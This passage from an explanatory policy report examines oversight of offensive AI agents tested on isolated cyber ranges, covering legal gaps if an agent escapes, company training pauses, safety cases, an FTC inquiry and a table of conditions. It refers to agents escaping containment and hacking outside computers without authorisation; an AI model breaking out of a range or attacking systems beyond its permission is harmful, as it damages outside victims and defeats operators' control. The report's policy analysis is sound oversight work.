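None of these laws specifies how to isolate a range, who should inspect it, or what an evaluator must do if an agent escapes. If Irregular connects a test to the internet by mistake, the direct duties fall on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. These companies can pass some of their duties on to Irregular by contract, but then enforcement is up to the company that hired it, which may prefer to avoid publicity. Legislators could close this gap without creating a new institution by applying the reporting duty to anyone who runs a frontier model with reduced safeguards, even if someone else trained it.

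### What did the companies and regulators do?

For most of 2026, the companies themselves decided when testing or training was too dangerous to continue. Anthropic halted its cyber tests, and it also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it stopped most work with tools on its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It restarted after testing and patching its training environment.

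These pauses delayed the companies' work, so they are better evidence of concern than a promise. But each company wrote its own conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. The October guidance keeps that arrangement, since it calls for approval by the organisation's own leadership. The people who approve a restart are therefore also under the most pressure to release the next model.

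OpenAI has called for safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the haulage range, the central claim might be that no agent can affect a computer outside it. The operator would support this claim with its connection tests, its record of near-misses and the results of attacks on its barriers, and explain why that evidence is enough. A safety case is more demanding than a checklist because a reviewer can challenge the weakest step in the argument. It improves on the present arrangement only if the reviewer is independent and can stop the test.

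The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could provide some outside pressure. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Johnson reports that the FTC could treat unauthorised hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Such a case wouldn't require proof that anyone meant to hack, which makes it more promising than a prosecution. It might do less for victims, because in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's power to recover money for them. Mills also mentions an inquiry by California's Attorney General, but that report needs confirmation too.

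For someone planning to run an offensive agent on a range in December 2026, the conditions stand as follows.

| Condition | Status | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Law | US and UK hacking laws protect computers outside the range | A clear offence for an operator whose agent attacks an outsider by mistake |
| Isolation | Guidance and company commitments | The agencies' practices; tighter internet controls at OpenAI, AISI and Irregular | A legal minimum for ranges |
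| Audit | Guidance | The agencies recommend independent auditors | Agreed criteria for ranges, and a duty in EU, Californian or New York law to have one audited |
| Incident reporting | Law for some developers, guidance for evaluators | EU and Californian duties, with New York's to follow; voluntary reports to US agencies | A duty on evaluators, and a fixed deadline for telling victims |
| Compensation | No dedicated scheme | Ordinary negligence claims; indemnities between developers and evaluators | Strict liability, compulsory insurance or a fund for victims |
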